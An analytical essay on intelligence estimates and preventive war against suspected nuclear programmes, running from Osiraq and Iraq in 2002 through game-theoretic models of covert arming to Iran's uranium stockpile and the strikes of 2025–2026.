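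*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Even the most sophisticated small bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Where a source gives only yearly output, the last column shows how long the reactor would have taken to make 5 kilograms.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
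|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| Official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | – | 4 years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | – | 10 to 30 years |

Israel's figure was physically possible. The CIA thought that output might reach 10 kilograms a year if Iraq surrounded the reactor core with uranium, but that Iraq could hardly do this without the French or the IAEA noticing. Like the American forecasts of Soviet bombers, the Israeli estimate described what a plant could produce if nothing interfered with production.

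Iraq would have faced several obstacles to diverting plutonium from the reactor. French technicians worked there every day. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have needed extra fuel, which France supplied and could cut off. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, objected that Iraq could shut inspectors out on a pretext, as it did for some months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His case still depends on France standing firm, which was not certain. France had tried to make Iraq accept a fuel unsuitable for weapons, but when Iraq refused, France delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

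In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to show that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain the knowledge it would need if it later acquired a better reactor that was not under inspection. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, claimed that Saddam had ordered a weapon in December 1979, before the raid. His testimony is doubtful because a former weapons inspector who had written with him came to think that he exaggerated his experiences.

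After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid, argues that it delayed Iraq critically because enriching uranium proved so hard. But he assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times Israel's own estimate. Nobody can say whether Iraq would have been closer to a bomb by 1991 without the raid. The raid did make the programme much harder to see, because Iraq replaced a reactor where many foreigners worked with secret sites.

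### The discoveries of 1991

In November 1990, while Iraq occupied Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that it would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium at once, on a larger scale than any intelligence service had assessed. The presidential WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq describes this as a humbling discovery that influenced American estimates from then on.

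The agencies had been less wrong about when Iraq could build a bomb than about the programme itself. In 1990 Jafar expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several problems in designing the weapon. A first bomb in the second half of the 1990s was therefore quite plausible. But analysts had overlooked most of the reasons for that date, so they had little cause to trust their methods.

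After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid equipment and documents, and admitted to its enrichment work only when IAEA inspectors confronted it with evidence that summer. It did not disclose much more until Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had organised the concealment, defected in 1995. Investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991, so Iraqi officials had spent four years hiding records of past work.

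In October 1997 the American agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb once it restarted its nuclear programme. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but they could not rule it out. Iraq would have the material between 1996 and 1998 if it had restarted in 1991, or between 2002 and 2004 if it restarted at the time of the estimate. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, giving Saddam a chance to restart the work unseen. Two years later the agencies still saw no major steps to do so, but in 2002 analysts worried that they might be surprised again, as they had been in 1991.

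### The estimate of October 2002

In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the main findings. Most agencies believed that Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear programme around the time the inspectors left. The agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own bomb material. If it obtained the material abroad, it could make a weapon within several months to a year. They had high confidence that Iraq already possessed chemical and biological weapons.

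The main evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme was a consignment of aluminium tubes it had tried to import in 2001. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate out the form used in bombs. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought that Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. The tubes matched the dimensions and alloy of those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. They were a poor choice for centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to produce one weapon a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000.

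The US Army's rocket specialists said the tubes were poorly suited to rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. The specialists did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Department of Energy had circulated them within the government in August 2001. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA treated this as a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove. US Air Force intelligence had reasoned similarly about missile sites in 1961.

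The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It believed Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons but thought the evidence was too weak to show that he had a coherent programme, and it refused to predict when he might have a bomb. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of the uranium reports. The most important of these, about uranium from Niger, turned out to be based on forged documents.

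The public could not learn how divided the experts were. As the Carnegie Endowment (2004) showed, the version published that October left out the nuclear dissents and the table of confidence levels. It used phrases such as "most analysts believe" where whole agencies had disagreed.

### What inspectors could certify

UN inspectors returned in November 2002, and the IAEA soon sided with the Department of Energy on the tubes. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Inspectors could visit suspect factories, test samples and interview scientists, but they could not prove that no laboratory or set of drawings remained hidden.

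Iraq's chemical and biological weapons were even harder to account for. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraq secretly destroyed its stocks in the summer of 1991, so inspectors were not there to count them. Hans Blix, who led the search for these weapons, could not fill the gaps in Iraq's accounts and asked for months, though not years, of further inspections.

Inspections can be useful without giving complete certainty. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that inspectors make the cheapest and most obvious sites unusable, so a government that wants to cheat has to spend more. As long as inspectors could stay, the United States had an alternative to trusting Iraq or invading it.

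After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its scientists. It found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991 and judged that Iraq had done no work on weapon design since then. The aluminium tubes were for rockets, and the only offer of uranium the group could trace came from a Ugandan businessman, whom Iraq had apparently turned down. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, said that Saddam was further from a bomb in 2003 than in 1991 (Salon, 2004). American analysts had therefore been wrong about the direction of the trend as well as its speed.

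The British Iraq Inquiry summarises the Iraq Survey Group's view that Saddam wanted to end UN sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. It was reasonable to forecast that he would try to rebuild them once sanctions ended, but this was a much weaker claim than that he had already started.

### Why Saddam did not remove the doubt

Saddam believed that unconventional weapons had saved his government several times. According to Iraq Survey Group findings quoted in emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), he credited chemical weapons with halting Iranian offensives in the 1980–88 war and helping to crush the 1991 Shia revolt. He also thought they had deterred the Americans from marching further in 1991. He therefore had reason to fear what Iran, or his own subjects, might do once they were sure the weapons were gone.

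Many accounts say that Saddam deliberately bluffed to make Iran think he still had banned weapons. But Iraq kept telling the United Nations that it had disarmed, most fully in a declaration of December 2002, so the bluff could work only if Iranian leaders disbelieved the same statements that Saddam needed the Americans to believe.

Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety better explains why he obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s. Inspectors looking for hidden documents had to search the palaces and offices of the security services that protected him. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. The United States government openly wanted to overthrow him, so full transparency could have exposed him to a coup or an air strike.

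Iraq's earlier lies also left it with less to gain from telling the truth. Braut-Hegghammer explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that new admissions made sanctions unlikely to end, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his subordinates. He ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but Iraqi officials kept acting as though they had something to hide.

In 2006 the CIA reviewed its errors and faulted its analysts for failing to see events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship", according to the National Security Archive. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that Saddam also misjudged the CIA, thinking it much better at spying than it was. If he assumed the agency already knew the weapons were gone, he would have seen little point in offering more proof.

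### Whether better intelligence would have prevented the war

The WMD Commission thought that the agencies could have come much closer to the truth, but that doubts would have lingered even if they had recruited one of Saddam's few confidants. The best realistic estimate in 2002 would have resembled the State Department's dissent, which found the evidence for a programme inadequate but did not rule one out.

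Scholars disagree about how much difference such an estimate would have made. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which believes the Bush administration invaded mainly to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which believes it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who have built a formal model of wars that result from mistaken fears of this kind, take the first view on the blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that Washington feared a large and rapid shift in power if Iraq acquired nuclear weapons. A critic replied there that everyone in the administration was already convinced of the danger, so uncertainty about Iraq's programme could not explain the decision.

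The National Intelligence Estimate cannot have created the administration's belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, although earlier CIA reports on aluminium tubes may have strengthened it. Vice-President Dick Cheney declared in August 2002 that there was no doubt Saddam had such weapons, and senators asked for the estimate only in September. ElBaradei's report later provided better information about the nuclear programme, but the invasion began thirteen days after it.

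Even if the estimate was right, the United States did not need to go to war that spring. Iraq was probably four to six years from a bomb and inspectors were back in the country, so the United States could have waited some months and still attacked before Iraq had one. Officials could answer that Iraq might get a bomb sooner by buying the material abroad, or that after the attacks of September 2001 they could not risk Saddam arming terrorists. But according to the same estimate, Iraq seemed for the moment to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States.

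An accurate estimate would have mattered more to the people the administration had to persuade than to President Bush himself. Congress voted to authorise force within two weeks of receiving the actual estimate, and the British government based its public case on Iraq's weapons. An accurate one might have lost him votes and allies, and might have won the inspectors more time. The evidence that it would have changed his mind is thin. According to the Arms Control Association, he was still defending the invasion in October 2004 on the ground that Saddam had kept the knowledge and intent to produce such weapons. However, he said this less than four weeks before an election, when he could hardly have called the war a mistake.

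### How sure officials should be

The administration also relied on an untested belief that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) uses this belief as an example of why officials' intuitions matter. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four defence colleges. Nearly every official assigned to the courses took part. Each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, giving 63,130 judgements in total.

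When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored their answers by the square of the error, so a lower score is better. Answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.250, while the average official scored 0.280. Two minutes of reading about this overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than always answering "50 per cent".

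Errors of this size could greatly affect a decision about preventive war. In the earlier calculation, striking is worth 50. Suppose that waiting is worth 40 if the rival has a secret programme and 60 if it does not. Leaders who are 90 per cent sure of the programme will value waiting at 42, which makes striking better by 8. If the true chance is 57 per cent, waiting is worth 48.6 and striking is better by only 1.4.

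The 57 per cent figure does not apply directly to the 2002 estimate, because Friedman measured quick answers to a survey, whereas intelligence agencies take weeks and argue over drafts. He cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which were, if anything, too cautious. Another study he cites covers 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first but improved over the years.

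Friedman's other main finding is more relevant to the dispute over the tubes. He asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others about the opposite statement. The two groups' average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 110. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. Friedman therefore advises analysts to divide the probability among several explanations, which in 2002 would have meant centrifuges, rockets and anything else the tubes might have been for. That September a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

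## A model of preventive war against a hidden programme

In 2002 American officials had to decide what to do about an Iraqi nuclear programme that they could neither find nor rule out. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, built a game-theoretic model of this problem and used the invasion of Iraq to illustrate it. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power are endogenous, meaning that they result from a government's decision to arm, whereas earlier theories of preventive war had usually treated a rising power as one whose economy was outgrowing its rival's. A government can hide a decision to arm, but the threat of war can also dissuade it from arming.

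Russia before 1914 fits this distinction, since its army programme would have shifted the balance within a few years and its economic growth would not. Slow growth can add up to a large shift over several decades, but the model is of little use for explaining such a gradual decline.

### How the game works

The game has two players, a target that may be arming and a stronger state that watches it. The target secretly decides whether to arm, at cost k. The watcher sees clear evidence with probability p if the target arms, and never sees such evidence if it does not. A lack of evidence could therefore mean that there is no programme or that the target has hidden it. The watcher then either strikes, which stops any programme, or offers a peaceful division of what the two states dispute. If it does not strike, a target that has armed will be stronger in the next period and can demand more.

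The effect of arming, E, is the extra share of the stake that the target gains in the next period. It equals δ[w(1) − w(0)], where w(1) and w(0) are what the target could expect from a war with and without the new weapons, and δ is the weight it gives to the future. C is the share of the stake that a preventive war destroys.

If E is no larger than k, the target gains nothing by arming and does not arm. If E is larger than k but no larger than C, the target arms and the watcher accepts this, because a war would harm it more than the shift would. If E exceeds both, clear evidence of arming always leads to a strike, so the target can gain from arming only if the watcher misses it. The target's expected gain is then at most (1 − p)E. When this is no more than k, the target does not arm, the watcher can infer this, and peace holds.

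When (1 − p)E exceeds k, neither side can follow a fixed policy. If the watcher always waited, the target would want to arm, but if the target always armed, the watcher would strike every time. The target would then be wasting its money and would stop arming, after which any further strike would kill people needlessly. In equilibrium each side therefore randomises, striking or arming just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

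The target pays k for certain and gains E only if the watcher misses the programme and then keeps the peace. If r is the probability of peace after ambiguous evidence, the target is indifferent when

(1 − p)rE = k, so r = k/[(1 − p)E].

The watcher has to judge how likely it is that a target with no visible programme is arming anyway. If the target arms with probability q, the probability that it arms unseen is q(1 − p), and the probability that the watcher sees nothing, for whatever reason, is 1 − qp. The watcher's suspicion is the first figure divided by the second. Striking costs C whatever the truth is, while waiting costs E only if the target is arming. The watcher is indifferent when

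[q(1 − p)/(1 − qp)] × E = C, so q = 1/[p + (1 − p)E/C].

The proofs are in an online appendix, which Debs and Monteiro (2016) later corrected in some minor points.

### A worked case

Suppose arming would shift 40 per cent of the stake (E = 0.4), a war would destroy 10 per cent (C = 0.1), and the programme would cost the target 5 per cent (k = 0.05). The watcher detects half of all programmes (p = 0.5). The formulas give q = 0.4 and r = 0.25.

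In 100 such confrontations, the target arms in 40. The watcher sees clear evidence in 20 of these and strikes. In the other 80 it sees nothing, although the target is hiding a programme in 20 of them. It strikes in three quarters of the 80, which adds 60 wars, 15 against targets that are arming and 45 against targets that are not. Of the 80 wars in total, 45 (56 per cent) are mistaken.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of p.

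| Chance of detecting a programme (p) | Target arms (q) | Peace after ambiguous evidence (r) | War | Share of wars that are mistaken | Target arms and escapes attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 13% | 88% | 75% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 25% | 80% | 56% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 63% | 69% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.87 | 72% | 96% | 64% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 0% | – | 0% |

Better intelligence makes war less likely and mistakes rarer, but most of the benefit comes near the threshold at which peace holds. Peace holds once p, the probability of detection, reaches 1 − k/E, which is 87.5 per cent in this case. Raising p from zero to 87 per cent lowers the probability of war by 24 percentage points, and raising it to 90 per cent removes the remaining 64. If the weapon were twice as powerful, the watcher would have to detect almost 94 per cent of programmes.

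The watcher also attacks on quite weak suspicion. After ambiguous evidence, it always puts the chance of a hidden programme at C/E, or 25 per cent here, which is enough to make attacking as attractive as waiting. A government in this position could admit that its target probably had no hidden programme and still have a coherent argument for war.

The oddest result is in the column for q, where Debs and Monteiro's formula implies that, below the threshold, better detection leads to more arming. A lack of evidence becomes more reassuring as detection improves, so the target can arm more often before the watcher's suspicion reaches 25 per cent. Its chance of getting the weapon without being attacked also rises. In their own summary, Debs and Monteiro write that states may be tempted to arm when their investments stay undetected, which suggests that poorer intelligence leads to more arming. This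 is right when comparing good intelligence with near-perfect intelligence, but not when comparing poor intelligence with good.

A similar model leads to a different conclusion about arming. In Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser's *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (2017), intelligence can err in both directions, and the target can open its facilities to prove its innocence. They find that less reliable intelligence never makes the target less likely to build a bomb, and makes it more likely over a considerable range. Since a few changes to the set-up reverse the relationship, the rise in q depends too much on the model's assumptions to serve as a prediction. In both models, an attacker with worse intelligence is more inclined to attack.

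### Why better strikes hit more innocent targets

In a longer version of the game, the two states face the same choice repeatedly, and a strike prevents the target from arming for N further periods. Debs and Monteiro find that as N rises, mistaken wars make up a larger share of all wars.

A strike that brings ten years of safety is worth launching on weaker suspicion than one that brings two. The target knows this and arms less often, but the watcher still strikes on ambiguous evidence as often as before, because r does not depend on N, so more of those strikes hit a target that was not arming. The simple game gives the same result if a more effective strike is treated as lowering the cost of war. With p at 0.5, reducing that cost from 0.1 to 0.06 means the target arms in 26 confrontations out of 100 instead of 40. The probability of war hardly changes, at 78 per cent, but the share of wars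 that are mistaken rises from 56 to 71 per cent.

Effective strikes also make war possible in more circumstances, since a watcher that could achieve little by striking would tolerate the programme. All this depends on the target knowing how effective the strikes would be. If an air force acquires better bombs in secret, the target has no reason to arm less.

The watcher could instead concede more of the stake in every period to persuade the target not to arm. But large concessions make a strike more tempting, because a strike would keep the target weak for N periods without any concessions. Debs and Monteiro show that no acceptable bargain may exist even when both states care about the future almost as much as the present.

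### Testing the assumptions

If both governments calculate perfectly, as the model assumes, the watcher's readiness to strike on ambiguous evidence depends on the target's costs and gains, not the watcher's own. If the cost of war in the example doubled to 0.2, the watcher would still strike three times out of four, but the target would arm 67 per cent of the time instead of 40. Interpreting q and r as each side's uncertainty about the other is more realistic than assuming that governments choose at random, but it doesn't remove this implication. The implication is hard to believe, because real leaders are surely more reluctant to start a war that costs twice as much.

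Leaders as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey would do worse than the model predicts. A watcher that overestimates the chance that the target is arming will strike whenever the evidence is ambiguous. A target that expects this has nothing to gain from arming, so every war will be a mistaken attack on a target that is not arming.

Debs and Monteiro also assume that both sides know how much the weapon would shift the balance. The only uncertainty is whether the target is building it. This assumption fits Iraq better than the missile gap, when Americans knew that the Soviet Union was building missiles but were wrong about how many. Misjudging the size of the shift would still matter, because the watcher strikes when its suspicion exceeds C/E. If the weapon would shift 20 per cent of the stake but leaders believe it would shift 40, they will strike once their suspicion passes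 25 per cent, when the threshold should be 50.

The absence of false alarms may be the model's most consequential assumption, because in 2002 the CIA took aluminium tubes meant for rockets as evidence of a nuclear programme. Suppose that p is 0.9, a value at which peace held in the table, but that the watcher also receives apparently clear evidence against 5 per cent of innocent targets. Complete peace is no longer stable. If the target never armed, every alarm would be false, the watcher would ignore them all, and the target could then arm safely. In the new equilibrium the target arms a little under 2 per cent of the time and the watcher strikes after 97 per cent of alarms. War breaks out in about 6 per cent of confrontations, still far below the 80 per cent at p = 0.5, but three quarters of these wars are against innocent targets.

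A strike may also fail, as an American raid on Baotou in 1964 would have done. If a strike has only an even chance of stopping the programme, the watcher's suspicion must reach 50 per cent, rather than 25, before it attacks. Even a successful strike can make the next programme harder to detect, as Israel's strike on Osirak did. That strike lowered p for the next round, whereas Debs and Monteiro keep p constant.

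Debs and Monteiro's model also does not fit the American naval programme of 1940. In the model, peace prevails when arming is perfectly visible, because the threat of war deters states from arming. That result assumes that a strike can stop the programme, and no Japanese strike could have closed American shipyards.

The model also assumes that both players know the value of p. In *Attacking a nuclear facility*, Ma and Biran (2023) examine a version of Jelnov and his colleagues' model in which only the attacker knows how good its intelligence is. More accurate intelligence benefits both countries if both know how accurate it is, but it may not benefit the target if only the attacker knows. Saddam Hussein reportedly thought the CIA was much better informed than it was, which would mean he misjudged p.

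A different objection concerns the target's intentions, since Debs and Monteiro assume that an armed target will use its strength to demand more. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder (2019) models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment reduces what the rival can gain by faking goodwill, which makes real cooperation more believable. Preventive war then makes sense only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. This is encouraging when leaders are unsure about a rival, but less useful when they feel certain, as most of the Bush administration did about Saddam.

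### Watching a programme advance

A nuclear programme takes years, and a state that suspects one can usually wait for more information. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) therefore models a programme with two stages. In each period, a programme in the first stage may advance to the second, and one in the second stage may produce a bomb. The suspicious state occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. It attacks if it finds the programme in the second stage, and it may also attack if it has gone too long without new information.

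The watcher's suspicion grows during this silence. Suppose the programme each year has a 20 per cent chance of moving from the first stage to the second and, once there, a 10 per cent chance of finishing. A watcher that knew the programme was in the first stage and has heard nothing since should put the chance that it has reached the second stage at 18 per cent after one year, 59 per cent after five and 80 per cent after ten. If the two probabilities are swapped, the watcher's estimate never rises above 44 per cent, because a programme that had reached the second stage, now the easier one, would probably have produced a bomb by then.

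Bas and Coe call a war mistaken if the programme is still in the first stage when the watcher attacks. This definition is looser than the one used for Iraq in 2003, because their target always has a programme. They find that a weapon with a larger effect, or a war with smaller losses, makes the watcher less patient and leads to more mistaken wars. Better monitoring generally makes the watcher more patient and mistaken wars rarer.

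Better monitoring can nevertheless help the target get a bomb. Suppose a nervous watcher faces the 20 and 10 per cent programme again and attacks after a single year without news. With no monitoring, the target has a 2 per cent chance of getting the bomb. If the watcher learns the programme's stage in half of all years, the chance rises to 3.3 per cent, because each reassuring report postpones the attack and gives the target another year to work. A patient watcher, which attacks only on firm news that the programme is in the second stage, benefits from better monitoring. Raising its chance of learning the stage from 10 to 50 per cent a year cuts the target's chance of success from 53 to 18 per cent.

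Large delays to a programme can have a similar perverse effect. If the last stage becomes much harder, the watcher generally waits longer before attacking, and in most of Bas and Coe's simulations this extra time more than offsets the target's slower progress.

To compare the theory with history, Bas and Coe coded 22 episodes and counted a programme as nearing success when American intelligence thought it might be four years or less from a bomb. They had no systematic estimates from other potential attackers such as Israel, so they mostly used American ones. Two of the best-known strikes fit poorly with the idea that attackers wait until a bomb seems close. Bas and Coe treat Iraq's programme before 1981 and Syria's before 2007 as not nearing success, because neither country had finished its reactor, yet Israel bombed both reactors. One likely reason is that a reactor is safer to bomb before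 it starts running and fills with radioactive material. The model does not include this difference between early and late strikes.

In a related theory of negotiated settlements, Bas and Coe argue that states can agree to stop a programme more easily when it is rudimentary or seems close to success than at stages in between. The state watching the programme can enforce a late deal by threatening immediate war, but can enforce an early one only through sanctions. It also has to offer more for a late deal, so a target that expects the better offer will refuse the early one and continue its programme.

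### Why openness can be dangerous

In Debs and Monteiro's game, an innocent target cannot prove its innocence, and it would gain little by doing so because the watcher's peaceful offer leaves it no better off than a war would. Real governments usually lose a great deal in a war, so an innocent one ought to invite inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it may refuse. Inspectors who can establish that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Some may be spies who recruit informers or help organise a coup.

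In the model, the target chooses whether to be open or closed, and an agreement has to satisfy both sides. The target must expect to lose more by cheating than it could gain, which requires a good chance of detection. The watcher must prefer the agreement to an attack, even after learning from inspections where the target is weak.

A simple example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose that avoiding an arms race or war gives the two states a benefit of 1 to share. For the target, cheating means a certain loss of 0.05 and a 10 per cent chance of a weapon worth 3, so its expected value is 0.25. The watcher will certainly notice a finished weapon, and its spies have a 10 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished one. A target that cheats therefore has a 19 per cent chance of losing its reward, and even a reward of the whole benefit would not deter it. If inspectors raise the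 chance of detecting unfinished work to 30 per cent, the target's chance of losing its reward rises to 37 per cent, and a reward of 0.68 is enough to deter it. That leaves 0.32 for the watcher. If what the inspectors learn makes an attack more than 0.32 better for the watcher than having no agreement, the watcher will attack, so the target has good reason to keep inspectors out.

Coe and Vaynman use this argument to explain why Saddam's fear of being overthrown led Iraq to obstruct inspectors. Jelnov and his colleagues suggest a different reason, that Saddam would have lost standing at home and in the region if he had revealed that he had no weapons. He could have had both fears at once, but tighter rules against spying might have eased his fear of being overthrown and would not have eased his fear of losing standing.

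Jelnov and colleagues also find that a state can attack an innocent target after its intelligence has correctly reported that there is no bomb. If the attacker thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a state which refuses inspections is building a bomb, and its intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time, a report of no bomb lowers the probability only to 37 per cent. With the payoffs used earlier, the attacker strikes whenever the probability is above 25 per cent, so it would still attack.

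Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off in the years between the world wars. France wanted inspections to assure itself that Germany remained militarily inferior, while Britain resisted them because they would reveal its own weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered only weapons that each side could count without entering the other's territory. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that improved monitoring technology can make agreements harder to reach if it also makes espionage more effective.

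Coe and Vaynman regard this trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control, but their most successful interwar example suggests that it is not the only one. The naval treaties limited large warships, which foreign spies could count reliably, so no country had to admit inspectors. Japan still left the treaty system in 1936 because it thought the ratio between the fleets was dangerous, even though it could observe that ratio well.

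## Iran's nuclear programme and the strikes since 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was much easier to observe than Iraq's had been in 2002. Until June 2025 IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily and knew how much of the most highly enriched uranium Iran held, to within a few kilograms. Governments disagreed mainly about what Iran meant to do with it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June and again in 2026, and by the end of 2026 the inspectors could no longer say where the uranium was.

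### From June 2025 to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over nuclear material and work at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran and the agency agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled that deal on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on its programme.

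American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026 without reaching a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Intense fighting wound down in April, but RFE/RL's *Hours After Trump Warning, US Resumes Air Strikes On Iran* describes a second night in a row of American strikes in June. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 278* reports that major operations were on hold in early December, although both sides were still exchanging strikes and blockading each other's shipping.

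### The stockpile before the strikes

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope U-235, and enriching it for a bomb raises that share to roughly 90 per cent. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran abandoned its commitments step by step. The figures in the table come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and are for uranium in gas form, which centrifuges can enrich further.

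| Enriched up to | 17 May 2025 | 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,221 kg | 2,391 kg |
| 5% | 5,509 kg | 6,024 kg |
| 20% | 275 kg | 184 kg |
| 60% | 409 kg | 441 kg |

The most important figure was Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA put at 440.9 kilograms. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the other eight from Iran's declarations and the enrichment plants' past output.

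Enriching about 44 kilograms of uranium from 60 to 90 per cent yields 25 kilograms, a common estimate of the amount needed for one bomb, and leaves 19 kilograms at 20 per cent. By this measure Iran had enough for ten bombs, which matches the IAEA's figure. At its rate of production over those four weeks, it was adding enough for another bomb about every five weeks.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Turning 43.75 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent into 25 kg at 90 per cent, enough for one bomb, takes about 56 units if the leftover 18.75 kg is at 20 per cent (25V(0.9) + 18.75V(0.2) − 43.75V(0.6), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]). Producing that 60 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about a hundred times as much work. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges. If each did one unit a year, roughly the output of Iran's oldest model, a tenth of them could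 finish the material for one bomb in ten days.

### How close Iran was, and whether it had decided

American estimates of this last step were similar. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought it would probably take Iran less than a week. A usable weapon would take longer, because Iran would have to turn the gas into metal, surround it with precisely timed explosives and fit the device to a missile. Inspectors could see much less of that work.

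The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in his address of 13 June that Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year or even a few months (reproduced in Israel Hayom, *Netanyahu's historic words*, 2025). CNN reported four days later that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a bomb and deliver it to a target. These estimates may conflict less than they seem to, since a crude device takes less work than a warhead that can survive a missile flight.

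All of them also depended on Iran deciding to build a bomb. On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate of the American intelligence agencies' shared judgement that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, Gabbard, 2025). But she also called the stockpile unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and said that more open discussion of such weapons in Iran had probably emboldened their advocates.

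Netanyahu claimed that Iran had recently taken steps it had never taken before to weaponise its uranium. Israel's ambassador Daniel Meron told the Conference on Disarmament that the attack followed a critical development in a covert weapons programme and was "the last window of opportunity" (Meron (2025), *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron at the plenary*). Neither offered evidence that an outsider could check.

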